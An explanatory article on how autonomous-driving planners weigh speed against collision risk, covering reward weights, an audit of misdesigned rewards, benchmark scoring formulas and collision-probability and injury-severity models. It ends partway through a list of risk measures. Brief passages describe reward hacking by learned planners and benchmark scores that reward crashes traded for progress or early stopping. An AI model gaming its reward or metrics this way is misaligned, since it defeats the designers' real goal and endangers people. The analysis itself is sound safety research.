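# How autonomous driving planners trade speed against safety: weights, learned values and ranked rules

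## What a driving planner decides, and how speed changes the risk of a crash

An autonomous driving planner is the part of an automated car's software that chooses the car's trajectory for the next few seconds, meaning its path along the road and its speed at each point. Such planners already work in ordinary traffic on a large scale. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, says it provides more than half a million rides a week (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

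Most of a planner's decisions are routine, such as what speed to drive on a street lined with parked cars, or whether a gap in oncoming traffic is long enough for a left turn. The faster option usually saves a few seconds but slightly increases the chance of a crash, or the harm if one happens. A car that accepted no risk could not drive, so every planner must contain some rule for choosing between the faster option and the safer one, even if nobody wrote that rule down.

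### One planning cycle

Suppose a car is travelling at 40 km/h on a two-way street, and a delivery van is stopped half in its lane. Perception software turns readings from cameras, radar and often lidar (a laser rangefinder) into a list of objects, each with a position, size and speed. Prediction software then gives each object one or more paths it may take, usually with a probability for each path. For example, it might predict that an oncoming car will probably keep coming and that a person behind the van may step out.

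The planner now generates candidate trajectories. The car could pull out at once at 40 km/h, edge round the van at 15 km/h, or stop behind it until the road is clear. The planner discards any trajectory the car cannot physically follow and compares the rest, often with a cost function, a formula that gives each trajectory a single number, with lower being better. The formula in effect sets how much extra risk is acceptable for each second saved. The car starts along the best trajectory, and the software repeats the whole process with new sensor readings several times a second for as long as the car drives.

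Because of this repetition, the planner may choose an eight-second trajectory of which the car follows only the first tenth of a second. The planner can therefore correct most prediction errors before they cause harm. Speed is harder to correct because braking takes time and distance. If a child runs out while the car is travelling at 50 km/h, the next planning cycle also starts at 50 km/h.

Engineers arrange these steps in two main ways. A modular system runs perception, prediction and planning as separate programs that pass readable data to one another. If its planner uses a written cost function, an engineer can find the term that penalises delay and the term that penalises passing close to a pedestrian. An end-to-end system is a single neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers adjusted during training. It turns sensor data into a trajectory or into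 steering and pedal commands. It also trades speed against safety, but the trade-off is not written in its code and has to be inferred by testing the car in many situations. Many real designs fall in between, such as a modular system with a learned planner, or an end-to-end network followed by a hand-written safety check.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) explains the vocabulary of learned planners in full. A policy maps what the car observes to what it does. Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce recorded human driving. In reinforcement learning, the policy learns by trial and error, usually in a simulator, without examples to copy. After each step it receives a reward, which is a number from a formula that the designer wrote (in effect a cost with the sign reversed). Training shifts the policy towards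 actions that lead to a high total reward.

That total has to include the future, and this is the job of the value function, an estimate of all the reward that will follow from a situation *s* if the car goes on driving by its present policy:

V(*s*) = expected value of (*r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …)

Here *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The choice of γ affects how cautious the planner is. With ten steps a second and γ at 0.99, a crash ten seconds away counts for about 37% as much as a crash now.

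The two kinds of training lead to different trades between speed and safety. A planner trained by imitation copies the trade the recorded drivers made, including their speeding. A planner trained by reinforcement learning learns to maximize its reward formula. This appeals to Li and colleagues, who think such a planner could come to drive better than people do, but it also means the formula must be designed carefully.

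### Stopping distance

The simplest link between speed and danger is the length of road a car needs in order to stop. During the reaction time *t* the car has not yet begun to brake, so at speed *v* it covers a distance *vt*. It then slows at a steady rate *a*. Braking to a standstill takes *v*/*a* seconds at an average speed of *v*/2, which comes to *v*²/2*a*. Altogether:

stopping distance = *vt* + *v*²/2*a*

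The table assumes a reaction time of one second and a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, roughly hard braking on dry asphalt.

| Speed | Reaction distance | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 8 m | 5 m | 13 m |
| 50 km/h | 14 m | 14 m | 28 m |
| 70 km/h | 19 m | 27 m | 46 m |

An automated system that reacted in half a second would shorten the stopping distance by 4 metres at 30 km/h and by 10 metres at 70 km/h. The braking distance, which grows with the square of speed, would not change.

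If a pedestrian steps out at exactly the distance a car needs to stop from 50 km/h, then on the same assumptions a car travelling at 55 km/h hits the pedestrian at about 28 km/h, and one travelling at 70 km/h hits at about 58 km/h. The first 5 km/h above 50 adds about 28 km/h at impact because a braking car loses most of its speed in the last few metres.

### Speed, injury and crash rates

In *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, Monfort and Mueller (2024) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, analysed 202 American crashes in which the front of a vehicle struck a pedestrian. They estimated the pedestrian's risk of death at 10% for an impact at 50 km/h, 50% at 68 km/h and 90% at 86 km/h. The risk of serious or fatal injury reaches 10% at a much lower speed, 24 km/h, and 50% at 49 km/h. In the example,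 the car that was doing 55 km/h therefore hits the pedestrian at more than the speed researchers commonly treat as safe, and the car that was doing 70 km/h leaves the pedestrian with nearly a one in four chance of dying.

The steepness of these curves seems more certain than their exact position. The sample is small, it leaves out children under 16, and severe crashes were so over-represented that Monfort and Mueller had to reweight the cases to match national figures. Earlier work estimated that the risk of death reached 10% at 39 km/h in American crashes from the 1990s and at 56 km/h in German ones. The risk also depends a good deal on the vehicle's shape. At an impact speed of 56 km/h, the estimated risk of serious or fatal injury was 52% for a front end as high as the median passenger car's and about 90% for one as high as the median pickup's, while at 24 km/h the two risks differed little.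 A planner tuned for a low saloon would therefore understate the harm if it were used in a tall truck.

Injury curves begin from a crash that has already happened. Whether faster traffic also crashes more often is a separate question, which Elvik, Vadeby and colleagues (2019), in *Updated estimates of the relationship between speed and road safety*, answered by pooling studies of roads where a new speed limit or new enforcement had changed the mean speed. The results fit a power law:

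crashes after / crashes before = (mean speed after / mean speed before)^α

Their best estimates of the exponent α are 3.9 for injury crashes and 5.5 for deaths, so a 10% rise in mean speed gives about 45% more injury crashes and 69% more deaths. The estimates rest on few studies (31 results for injury crashes and 18 for deaths), nearly all from rich countries. *Review of Speed and road crashes relationship in low-and-middle-income countries* (Fondzenyuy et al., 2025) found no conclusive evidence that the same law holds where cars share the road with many slower kinds of vehicle.

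Elvik and colleagues found no sign that better brakes and stability control have weakened the link between speed and crashes. They suggested that such systems may even strengthen it. Where an older car might have crashed at both 50 and 55 km/h, a modern one can just avoid the crash at 50. This is still a conjecture, and they presented it as one, but if they are right, an automated car with quick reactions has more to gain from a small reduction in speed than a human driver has.

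A planner controls one car's speed, so data on individual drivers are more relevant to it than data on the mean speed of traffic. Elvik and colleagues re-analysed three Australian studies that compared the speeds of cars in crashes with those of other cars, and found a relationship of the same shape as the one for mean speed, perhaps slightly weaker. The Australian studies did not control for who was driving. People who drive fast may also take other risks, which could explain some of the apparent effect of speed. Software doesn't share those habits, so the size of the effect for an automated car is less certain than the exponents suggest, though the physics of stopping still applies.

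In September 2023, Wales lowered the default speed limit on restricted roads, which are mostly in built-up areas, from 30 to 20 mph (48 to 32 km/h). Transport for Wales's *Vehicle speed monitoring data* shows that mean speed at the monitoring sites fell from 28.5 mph in the summer before the change to 25.1 mph a year later. Senedd Research's *What impact has 20mph had on road safety in Wales?* (2026) reports that injury collisions on 20 and 30 mph roads fell by 22.5% from the second quarter of 2023 to the end of 2024, against 4.7% in England. The direction is consistent with the pooled studies, though an exponent of 3.9 would have given a fall of nearly 40%. These figures are a poor test of the exponent because the collision count includes roads that kept their 30 mph limit. The Office for Statistics Regulation (2026), the British watchdog for official figures, also warned against confident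 claims about cause, because traffic volume and weather affect the numbers too.

### Why slower is not always safer

The slowest trajectory is not always the safest. A car that brakes hard for a shadow risks being hit from behind, and one that crawls down a slip road has to join fast traffic at a much lower speed. Other people also respond to what the car does. Wongpiromsarn (2026) observes in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* that a car that slows near a crosswalk may make a pedestrian more likely to cross in front of it.

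Wongpiromsarn also gives the harder case of a highway with a limit of 65 mph (105 km/h) where most people drive at 80 mph (129 km/h). The automated car can obey the limit or match the traffic, and either choice may raise the risk of an accident. If it drives at 65 mph for 20 miles, more than four and a half miles of traffic will catch up with it at a closing speed of 15 mph, and every driver in its lane will have to brake or move over. Driving at 80 mph avoids this but breaks the law. On the assumptions used above, the car also needs 127 metres to stop instead of 89, and it hits anything in its way with about 50% more kinetic energy.

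Researchers agree that driving much faster than surrounding traffic is riskier, but they disagree about driving slower. In *Driving speed and the risk of road crashes*, Aarts and van Schagen (2006) reviewed the older studies and found that much faster vehicles always had a higher crash rate, while the evidence on much slower ones was inconclusive. The Dutch road safety institute SWOV concludes in *How do speed differences affect road safety?* that the risk for slower-than-average vehicles is neither higher nor lower than normal. It notes that the older studies that found extra danger at low speeds had included cars that were manoeuvring.

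Elvik (2019), in *A comprehensive and unified framework for analysing the effects on injuries*, calculates that on Norwegian roads with a mean speed of 76 km/h, a driver at 96 km/h has nearly five times the death rate of a driver at the mean, and a driver at 56 km/h has about a fifth of it. The second figure comes from extending a curve to lower speeds rather than from counting the crashes of slow cars, so it is not conclusive. IIHS accepts that traffic with less variation in speed has fewer crashes, because drivers overtake and change lanes less, but adds that the risk of death depends on the speed at the time of the crash, not on the difference in speed between vehicles.

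On balance, these findings give little support to the idea that 80 is the safer choice. They also do not show that 65 is safe among cars doing 80, since drivers who stay that much slower than traffic for miles are probably rare in the data. Driving 20 miles at 80 instead of 65 saves about three and a half minutes. Being allowed on the freeway saves far more time. *Waymo is finally ready for freeway service* (Lee, 2025) recounts a 2023 race across Phoenix in which a Tesla took the interstate and finished in about 26 minutes, while a Waymo confined to surface streets needed nearly 55.

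When Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, its policy was to keep to the speed limit except in rare situations. Lee expected that this might leave its cars driving well below the speed of traffic. The company suspended driverless freeway rides a year later. Sataua reports that it did so because of incidents at a construction closure and a police traffic break, not because of speed.

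A designer's conclusion about such a road can enter the planner as a weight, a limit, a learned value or a rank. A weight multiplies each objective, such as travel time or collision risk, before the planner adds them up, so enough time saved can make up for some added risk. A limit rules out every trajectory above a set level of risk or speed, however much time it would save. A learned value comes from training on human driving or simulated experience, and is stored in the network's parameters rather than in a hand-written formula. A rank places one objective, such as safety, above another, such as travel time, so the planner compares travel times only between equally safe trajectories.

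## Weighted costs: how many seconds of travel time a crash is worth

Published research on learned planners usually writes the trade-off between speed and safety as a weighted sum, which Li and colleagues describe as the typical reward in reinforcement learning for driving. With four common objectives it looks like this:

reward = *w*₁ × progress − *w*₂ × collision − *w*₃ × discomfort − *w*₄ × rule violations

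Progress may be metres travelled, or seconds of delay with a minus sign. Collision is 1 if the car crashes and 0 if it doesn't. Discomfort grows with hard braking and sharp steering. The last term counts offences such as running a red light. In a rulebook, which ranks driving rules by importance, all four would share one rank.

The exchange rate between time and crashes follows from the weights. If a second of delay costs *a* and a crash costs *b*, a planner that maximises its average reward takes the faster option whenever

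*a* × seconds saved > *b* × added probability of a crash

A crash is therefore worth *b*/*a* seconds. In 2018 Isele and colleagues trained a simulated car to cross intersections where other vehicles may be hidden. Their reward deducted 0.01 for each 0.2-second step and 10 for a crash, according to *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021). Leaving aside a small bonus for arriving, a crash was worth 200 seconds. If pulling out round the delivery van immediately saves five seconds, a planner with these weights would accept an extra crash risk of up to one in 40.

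### Comparing a drive with staying parked

Few people can say whether a crash penalty of 10 or 1,000 is right, but nearly everyone agrees that a car should stay parked rather than set off towards a certain crash. Knox and colleagues built a test on this. They calculate the total reward for three drives: one that reaches its destination, one that goes well until it crashes halfway, and one in which the car never moves. They then look for the probability of success *p* at which setting off and staying parked have the same average reward:

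reward(parked) = *p* × reward(success) + (1 − *p*) × reward(crash)

Suppose that staying parked scores 0, completing a 10 km trip scores +10 and crashing scores −100. The planner breaks even when *p*, the probability of completing the trip, is 100/110, or ten completed trips for every crash. Assuming the crashed trip covers half its length, that is 10.5 trip lengths, or 105 km, per crash. The planner drives if it expects to crash less often than that.

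To require 500,000 km per crash instead, the designer would have to raise the penalty to almost 500,000. The break-even distance also depends on the length of the trip. With the same +10 and −100 on a 1 km trip, the planner would break even at 10.5 km per crash, so a designer who copies weights from one task to another may change the safety standard without noticing.

### The 2021 audit

Knox and colleagues surveyed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, most of them from leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and examined ten closely. Only one of the ten fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and stopping conditions, so the researchers had to write to authors for the missing details. The car could not crash in one paper's task, which left nine rewards to test.

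Under seven of the nine rewards, the drive that crashes halfway scored higher than staying parked. For example, in the reward that Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka used in 2019 for a simulated roundabout, a car moving at 5 metres per second earned 5 points every tenth of a second and lost 10 points for a crash, so a crash cancelled a fifth of a second of driving. Knox and colleagues estimated that driving halfway and crashing earned about 600 points, while staying parked lost 50.

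The other two rewards ranked the drives correctly but allowed high crash rates. Isele and colleagues' reward broke even at 0.11 km per crash, which means a one in six chance of crashing on a 20-metre turn. The strictest of the nine rewards came from LeTS-Drive, a 2019 planner for driving through crowds. It broke even at about 1 km per crash, which is still 2,000 times the crash rate that Knox and colleagues roughly estimated for a drunk 16 to 17-year-old American driver.

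These figures depend on assumed speeds and route lengths. One of the seven rewards that failed the first comparison was also for a racing video game, where real safety standards don't apply. The penalty for staying parked also depends on when the simulation stops. Isele and colleagues allowed 20 seconds in scenarios with a clear view and 60 in those without. With the other assumptions unchanged, the longer limit would cut the break-even distance from 0.11 km to about 0.05 km per crash, even though the danger is the same. Still, better assumptions are unlikely to close a 2,000-fold gap.

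The test measures how much risk a reward permits, which can differ from how often the trained car crashes. If the car can avoid crashes with almost no delay, even a small penalty may be enough. The weights matter when the car has to give something up to be safe, as it does at the van.

The way designers chose these weights partly explains them. Designers told Knox and colleagues how they had set the reward in eight of the papers, and in all eight they had adjusted it by trial and error until the trained car drove acceptably. At least 13 of the 19 papers rewarded particular ways of driving, such as staying near the lane centre or avoiding lane changes, as well as outcomes. Researchers call this reward shaping. It can speed up learning, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian, and a car may collect shaping rewards at the expense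 of the real goal (a form of reward hacking).

Designers have a practical reason for keeping crash penalties low. Early in training a car crashes constantly, so with a large penalty it may learn to stay still and never gather the experience it needs to improve. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but argue that the reward should describe the task, and that the right penalty for a crash does not depend on how well the car currently drives. They suggest starting from a policy that can already drive, or raising the crash penalty from a low value to its true value as the car improves. They did not test either remedy, and listed a demonstration as future work. Their argument is convincing for the finished planner, since a car that would crash too often should stay parked, but it does not settle how hard such a planner is to train.

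They also suggest expressing every objective in money, so that the designer no longer has to invent weights. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. Assuming for illustration that a passenger's time is worth $20 an hour, one death is worth 580,000 hours, or about 66 years, of travel time. Saving five seconds would then justify an added risk of death of about one in 400 million. This isn't directly comparable with the one in 40 above, because most crashes kill nobody, but that can't explain such a large difference. The designer would still face hard choices, such as what a breach of traffic law costs or whether a ride that ends halfway is worth half a ride.

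### Rewards since the audit

*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) found some of the same problems. Some rewards add up safety, progress, comfort and rule-following without weights, which gives safety the same weight as progress. Others use explicit weights, but designers have no clear guidelines for setting them. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which covers work in the CARLA simulator, lists collision penalties, speed control and distance from the lane centre among the most common reward terms.

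Several newer papers give enough detail for a rough version of Knox and colleagues' test. *A Safety-Oriented Self-Learning Algorithm for Autonomous Driving* (2024) gives forward progress a weight of 1.5, subtracts 5 for a crash and adds 10 for arrival. If the formula measures progress in metres, a crash cancels the reward for about three metres of driving. A car that crashes halfway through a 100-metre drive would then score at least 70, while a car that stays parked would score roughly 0.

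*Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives the planner 25 points for arriving and deducts 10 for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. On these terms alone, the planner scores higher on average by setting off than by staying parked, even with a 60% chance of hitting a pedestrian. Leaving the road also loses 15 points, so swerving onto an empty verge carries the same penalty as hitting a person. Safe reinforcement learning often handles safety through a separate limit as well, so this reward may not be the planner's whole objective.

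Two papers from 2026 deliberately vary the penalty for a crash. Both use self-play, in which copies of one policy drive the simulated vehicles. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* gives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal. For a crash, it deducts between 0 and 3, depending on the setting, plus a tenth of the speed in metres per second. The penalty for a crash at 10 metres per second therefore equals the reward for one to four goals. Even at the most cautious setting, a 20% chance of crashing and an 80% chance of reaching the goal would break even if nothing else counted.

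In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask et al. (2026) give a reward of 0.25 for each waypoint and draw the crash penalty from a range that starts at zero. At 10 metres per second, the largest penalty equals the reward for eight waypoints. They vary the penalty to fill the simulator with different kinds of drivers, including careless ones, so the low end of the range is weak evidence of how they would want a passenger car to behave.

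These examples are too few to estimate a rate for the whole field, but they show that rewards that would fail the 2021 test have continued to appear.

### Pricing the approach to a crash

A penalty that applies only at the moment of collision doesn't distinguish a near miss from a safe pass. A car that passes a parked van with ten centimetres to spare incurs the same penalty as one that leaves a metre, which is none. In theory the value function makes up for this by assigning low values to situations that often lead to a crash. But the car has to learn those values from crashes in training, and it will learn them poorly if crashes are rare or the discount factor is low.

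*Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025) adds the case of a stationary obstacle that blocks the road, where a person would wait. If the reward penalizes every second of delay, a long enough expected wait carries a larger total penalty than driving into the obstacle. With the intersection example's penalties of 0.05 per second and 10 per crash, and no discounting, this happens once the expected wait exceeds 200 seconds. A larger crash penalty raises that threshold but doesn't remove it.

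Their own reward charges for risk at every step. Progress and risk have equal weight, driving style has a quarter of that weight and comfort a sixteenth. The risk term compares the distance to another vehicle or obstacle with two desired clearances. One is fixed at 2 metres lengthwise and half a metre sideways. The other grows with speed, using an adapted version of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of safe-distance formulas based on worst-case assumptions. For a stationary obstacle ahead, the second clearance is the distance the car would cover if it accelerated throughout its reaction time ρ and then braked gently:

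clearance = *v*ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v* + *a*ρ)²/2*b*

With their values (ρ = 0.3 s, acceleration *a* = 6 m/s² and braking *b* = 4 m/s²), the car should keep about 4 metres away at 3 metres per second and nearly 10 metres away at 6 metres per second, its top speed. A further formula turns distance into a penalty:

penalty = [((|*d*ₓ| − *c*ₓ)/*r*ₓ)^*P*ₓ + ((|*d*ᵧ| − *c*ᵧ)/*r*ᵧ)^*P*ᵧ + 1]^(−*P*)

Here *d* is the distance between the centres of the two vehicles, *c* the distance at which they would touch and *r* the desired clearance, each measured lengthwise (*x*) and sideways (*y*). The exponents control how steeply the penalty falls from 1 at contact to nearly zero well beyond the desired clearance. For vehicles on crossing paths, the speed-dependent part uses time to collision instead and rises from 0 at seven seconds to 1 at 0.7 seconds. Driving at top speed also earns at most 1 per step, so a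 car at top speed in the greatest danger gains nothing from the two terms combined and has a reason to slow down before a collision.

Abouelazm and colleagues trained cars at seven simulated intersections without traffic lights and tested them at three others. The baseline in the table uses the same reward without the risk term.

| Share of obstacles and vehicles present | Collisions: baseline | Collisions: with risk term | Off-road: baseline | Off-road: with risk term | Success: baseline | Success: with risk term |
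|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35.5% | 19.6% | 0.2% | 7.3% | 64.0% | 73.1% |
| 75% | 53.9% | 30.5% | 0.1% | 8.9% | 45.5% | 60.6% |
| 100% | 62.7% | 38.8% | 0.0% | 12.8% | 36.3% | 48.4% |

Collisions fell by 21 percentage points on average, or about two fifths. Speed barely changed, with the cars driving slightly faster than the baseline in the lightest traffic and slightly slower in the densest. However, they left the road far more often. Abouelazm and colleagues call this a necessary trade-off, but it may also come from the formula, which penalizes getting close to a vehicle heavily and drifting towards the road edge only lightly. Collisions and road departures combined fell by only 9 to 15 points. In the densest traffic the car still crashed in nearly two runs out of five, so the experiment provides evidence that the risk term helps in training but little evidence about real roads.

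The waiting problem also partly remains. The reward has no penalty for running out of time, but its driving-style term subtracts 0.125 per step when the car is stationary, because it is below the desired speed. Without discounting, 200 of those steps add up to the same penalty as a crash at very low speed.

Knox and colleagues would probably count the whole risk term as reward shaping, since they put rewards for keeping away from other vehicles in that category. A car can pass close to another without harm. The term is easier to defend if it scales with the probability and severity of a crash, which hand-picked clearances only approximate.

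### What benchmark scores reward

Researchers compare planners on public benchmarks, whose scores contain trade-offs of their own. The leaderboard of CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a factor for infractions. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* gives that factor as

1 / (1 + sum of the coefficients of all infractions)

The coefficient is 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.7 for hitting a vehicle and 0.4 for running a red light. A car that completes the route but hits one pedestrian therefore scores 50, the same as a car that drives perfectly but stops halfway. Hitting a second pedestrian lowers the score by only another 17 points. Driving much slower than nearby traffic adds a coefficient of up to 0.4 for each quarter of the route. With the maximum slowness penalty in all four quarters, a car that hit nobody would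 score 38, compared with 50 for a car that kept pace with traffic and hit one pedestrian.

Until March 2025 the penalties multiplied one another. In CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, each pedestrian hit halved the score and each vehicle hit multiplied it by 0.6. CARLA changed the formula because entrants found they could score higher by ending the simulation early. Under the old formula, a car that hits four vehicles per route, evenly spaced, scores 13 if it finishes and 18 if it stops halfway. Under the new one, it scores 26 if it finishes and 21 if it stops halfway. The change removed the incentive to stop, but now a car that crashes at a steady rate raises its score by driving farther, however high that rate is.

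Two other benchmarks, nuPlan and NAVSIM, average some measures and multiply the result by others. nuPlan, from the automated-driving company Motional, simulates short scenarios based on recorded traffic. NAVSIM scores planned trajectories on recorded scenes. *Driving on Registers* (2026) explains that failing a multiplied measure can reduce the whole score to zero, while averaged measures allow compromises, such as less comfort for more progress.

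| Benchmark | Multiplied (gates) | Added, with weights |
|---|---|---|
| nuPlan | at-fault crashes, staying on the road, driving direction, minimum progress | time to collision 5, progress 5, speed limit 4, comfort 2 |
| NAVSIM v1 | at-fault crashes, staying on the road | time to collision 5, progress 5, comfort 2 |
| NAVSIM v2 | as v1, plus driving direction and traffic lights | time to collision 5, progress 5, lane keeping 2, two comfort measures 2 each |

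*Supplementary Material for Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) lists the nuPlan weights, and *FlowR2A* (2026) gives the NAVSIM formulas. According to Motional's *nuplan-devkit*, a planner scores zero for a scenario if it has an at-fault crash with a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist, or if it covers less than 20% of the distance the human driver covered. Hitting a single object such as a traffic cone halves the score.

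Within one scenario, no amount of progress makes up for hitting a person. But the final score is an average over many scenarios, so progress in some can make up for a crash in another. A crash loses at most one full scenario score, and progress makes up 5/16 of each score, so one crash is worth at most the progress from 3.2 scenarios. At 15 seconds per scenario, that is 48 seconds of human driving. A planner could cause one more crash per hundred scenarios, or every 25 minutes of driving, and keep the same average score by covering about 3% more of the human driver's distance in the rest.

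The time-to-collision measure in nuPlan gives some credit for avoiding danger before a crash, but the score is all or nothing. A planner gets full marks if the time to collision always stays above 0.95 seconds and zero otherwise, so a minimum of one second scores the same as a minimum of three.

Both benchmarks also compare planners with human drivers. Dauner and colleagues note that nuPlan's human drivers often speed, so no planner can realistically match their progress while obeying the limit. The weights still favour obeying the limit. If the human drives at 55 km/h where the limit is 50, a planner that copies the human loses about 0.16 on the speed-limit measure, while one that obeys the limit loses about 0.03 on progress. NAVSIM's formulas have no speed-limit term. Its second version also cancels a penalty when the human driver broke the same rule, as *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop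 Driving?* (2026) explains.

A planner can use the same weights as the benchmark that scores it. PDM-Closed, by Dauner and colleagues, is the core of the planner that won the 2023 nuPlan competition. It generates 15 candidate trajectories, simulates each for four seconds and picks the best by a formula very close to nuPlan's own, with the same weights. If it predicts that the chosen trajectory will lead to a crash within two seconds, it brakes hard instead, regardless of the trajectory's score.

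### How much the exact weights matter

Some planners depend heavily on their weights. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) describes a cycle in which an engineer sets the weights, finds a situation where they produce the wrong behaviour, and revises them, sometimes after the system is in use.

Other planners work with a wide range of weights. Said, Talj and colleagues (2022), in *Tuning and Costs Analysis for a Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, ran one planner with 50 random sets of weights on smoothness, consistency with the previous plan, lane tracking and two kinds of safety. The planner completed two simple overtaking scenarios with all 50 sets, and completed a harder one with a tight gap and oncoming traffic with 46. The four sets that failed had low weights on sideways clearance and high weights on lane tracking. After Said and colleagues narrowed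 the ranges, the planner completed every scenario with all 50 sets. They contrast this with a 2017 planner by Mouhagir and colleagues that was very sensitive to its weights.

The starting ranges already excluded weights that preliminary simulations had shown to be unreasonable, which makes the result look somewhat stronger than it is. The planner's design probably explains more of the result. Before applying the weights, the planner rules out any candidate path on which the car couldn't stop before reaching an obstacle. If no paths remain, it stops the car. The weights only affect the choice among the remaining paths, and none of the five costs is travel time, so no setting could make the car faster by accepting a higher risk of a crash.

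## Measuring collision risk: probability, severity and rare outcomes

A fixed penalty for passing within half a metre of an obstacle is the same for a cyclist and a lamp post. A risk-based planner instead estimates the probability that each trajectory will end in a collision and the severity of the resulting injuries, then multiplies the two.

### From predicted positions to a collision probability

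Nobody can predict exactly where a cyclist will be in two seconds, so prediction software outputs a spread of positions, often a normal distribution (a bell curve) around the most likely one. For each moment of a candidate trajectory, the planner adds up the probability of every position in which the cyclist and the car would overlap. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving*, write this as an integral:

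P(collision) = ∫ *p*(*y*) d*y*, taken over all *y* in *A*

Here *y* is the other road user's position and heading relative to the car, *p*(*y*) is the predicted probability density, and *A* is the set of all *y* at which the two shapes touch.

Suppose the planner expects to pass the cyclist with one metre to spare, and the sideways prediction error has a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. The car and cyclist touch if the error towards the car exceeds one metre, or two standard deviations, which has a probability of 2.3%. Halving the standard deviation to 0.25 metres would reduce the probability to about 0.003%.

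Calculating collision probability by integrating over every possible overlap of two rectangular vehicles is slow. Tolksdorf and colleagues therefore cover each vehicle with overlapping circles that reach slightly beyond its outline. This speeds up the calculation and can only raise the computed probability for a given prediction of the vehicles' motion. If that prediction is wrong, the result may still be too low.

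A street usually holds several road users, each with several possible futures. Li, Que and colleagues (2026), in *CoSel*, combine them for a planner that uses detections from roadside sensors and other vehicles as well as its own:

P(safe) = product over all road users *i* of [(1 − *e*ᵢ) + *e*ᵢ × Σ *w*ᵢₘ*s*ᵢₘ]

The term *e*ᵢ is the probability that road user *i* exists, *w*ᵢₘ is the probability of that road user's future *m*, and *s*ᵢₘ is 1 if the trajectory avoids that future and 0 otherwise. Suppose the software estimates a 90% chance that someone is standing behind the delivery van, and a 20% chance that this person, if present, will step into the car's path. The factor for that person is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82. An oncoming car with a 5% chance of drifting across contributes a factor of 0.95. The product is 0.78, so the trajectory has a collision risk of 22%. Multiplying the factors assumes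 that road users move independently, although they actually react to one another.

### From a collision to an injury

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, estimate harm from the sudden change in velocity that a collision causes. For road user A in a collision with road user B, it is

Δ*v*_A = *m*_B/(*m*_A + *m*_B) × √(*v*_A² + *v*_B² − 2*v*_A*v*_B cos α)

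where *m* is mass, *v* is speed and α is the angle between the two directions of travel. If a 1,500 kg car at 50 km/h hits a 75 kg pedestrian crossing at 5 km/h, the pedestrian's velocity changes by 48 km/h and the car's by about 2 km/h.

A second formula turns this change into a harm score between 0 and 1:

*H* = 1/(1 + e^(*c*₀ − *c*₁Δ*v* − *c*_area))

Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the coefficients to American crash data, using the probability of a serious injury as their measure. They used one set for people inside vehicles and another for pedestrians and cyclists. The term *c*_area depends on which part of the vehicle takes the impact. They deliberately left out age and sex.

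The risk to one road user is then the highest value that probability times harm reaches during the trajectory. Adding the values from every moment would count the same crash many times, but taking the maximum can understate the risk. If a pedestrian might step out at any of ten moments, with a 1% chance at each, the total chance could be close to 10%, while the maximum is 1%. Geisslinger and colleagues treat collisions with different road users as independent and combine the risks to the car's occupants as 1 − (1 − *R*₁)(1 − *R*₂)…

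Tolksdorf and colleagues measure severity by energy instead:

severity = *w* × *m*₁*m*₂/(2(*m*₁ + *m*₂)) × speed term

The speed term is *v*₁² + *v*₂² for a head-on collision, *v*₁² when the car drives into another's side, and *v*₁² − *v*₂² when it runs into another from behind. These terms only roughly approximate the energy that a crash releases, which depends on the square of the closing speed. For two cars that meet head-on, each travelling at 50 km/h, the formula gives half the correct value. For a car at 50 km/h that runs into the back of one at 40 km/h, it gives nine times the correct value. The weight *w*, which Tolksdorf and colleagues set lowest for rear-end collisions, may offset part of the error.

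A designer can also assign a number to each type of object. In *Path Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Minimal Collision Severity*, Wang and Gerdts (2024) multiply this number by the relative speed. Their illustrative values are 40 or 200 for pedestrians, 30 for buses, 20 for cars and 10 for buildings, and they say an expert commission should choose the real ones. Scoring a building at half the value of a car makes sense only if harm to the autonomous car's own passengers counts for little.

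### One street, two speeds and four risk measures

Each trajectory now has a range of possible outcomes, with a probability and a cost for each. To compare trajectories, the planner needs a risk measure, a rule that turns this range into one number. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, compare the usual ones:

- Expected value is the average cost, with each outcome weighted by its probability.
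- Worst case is the highest cost that can occur.
- Value at risk (VaR) at level α is the lowest cost that the outcome exceeds with a probability of at most α: VaR_α(*Z*) = min{*z* : P(*Z* > *z*) ≤ α}.
- Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α is the average cost of the worst fraction α of outcomes: CVaR_α(*Z*) = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR_τ(*Z*) dτ.

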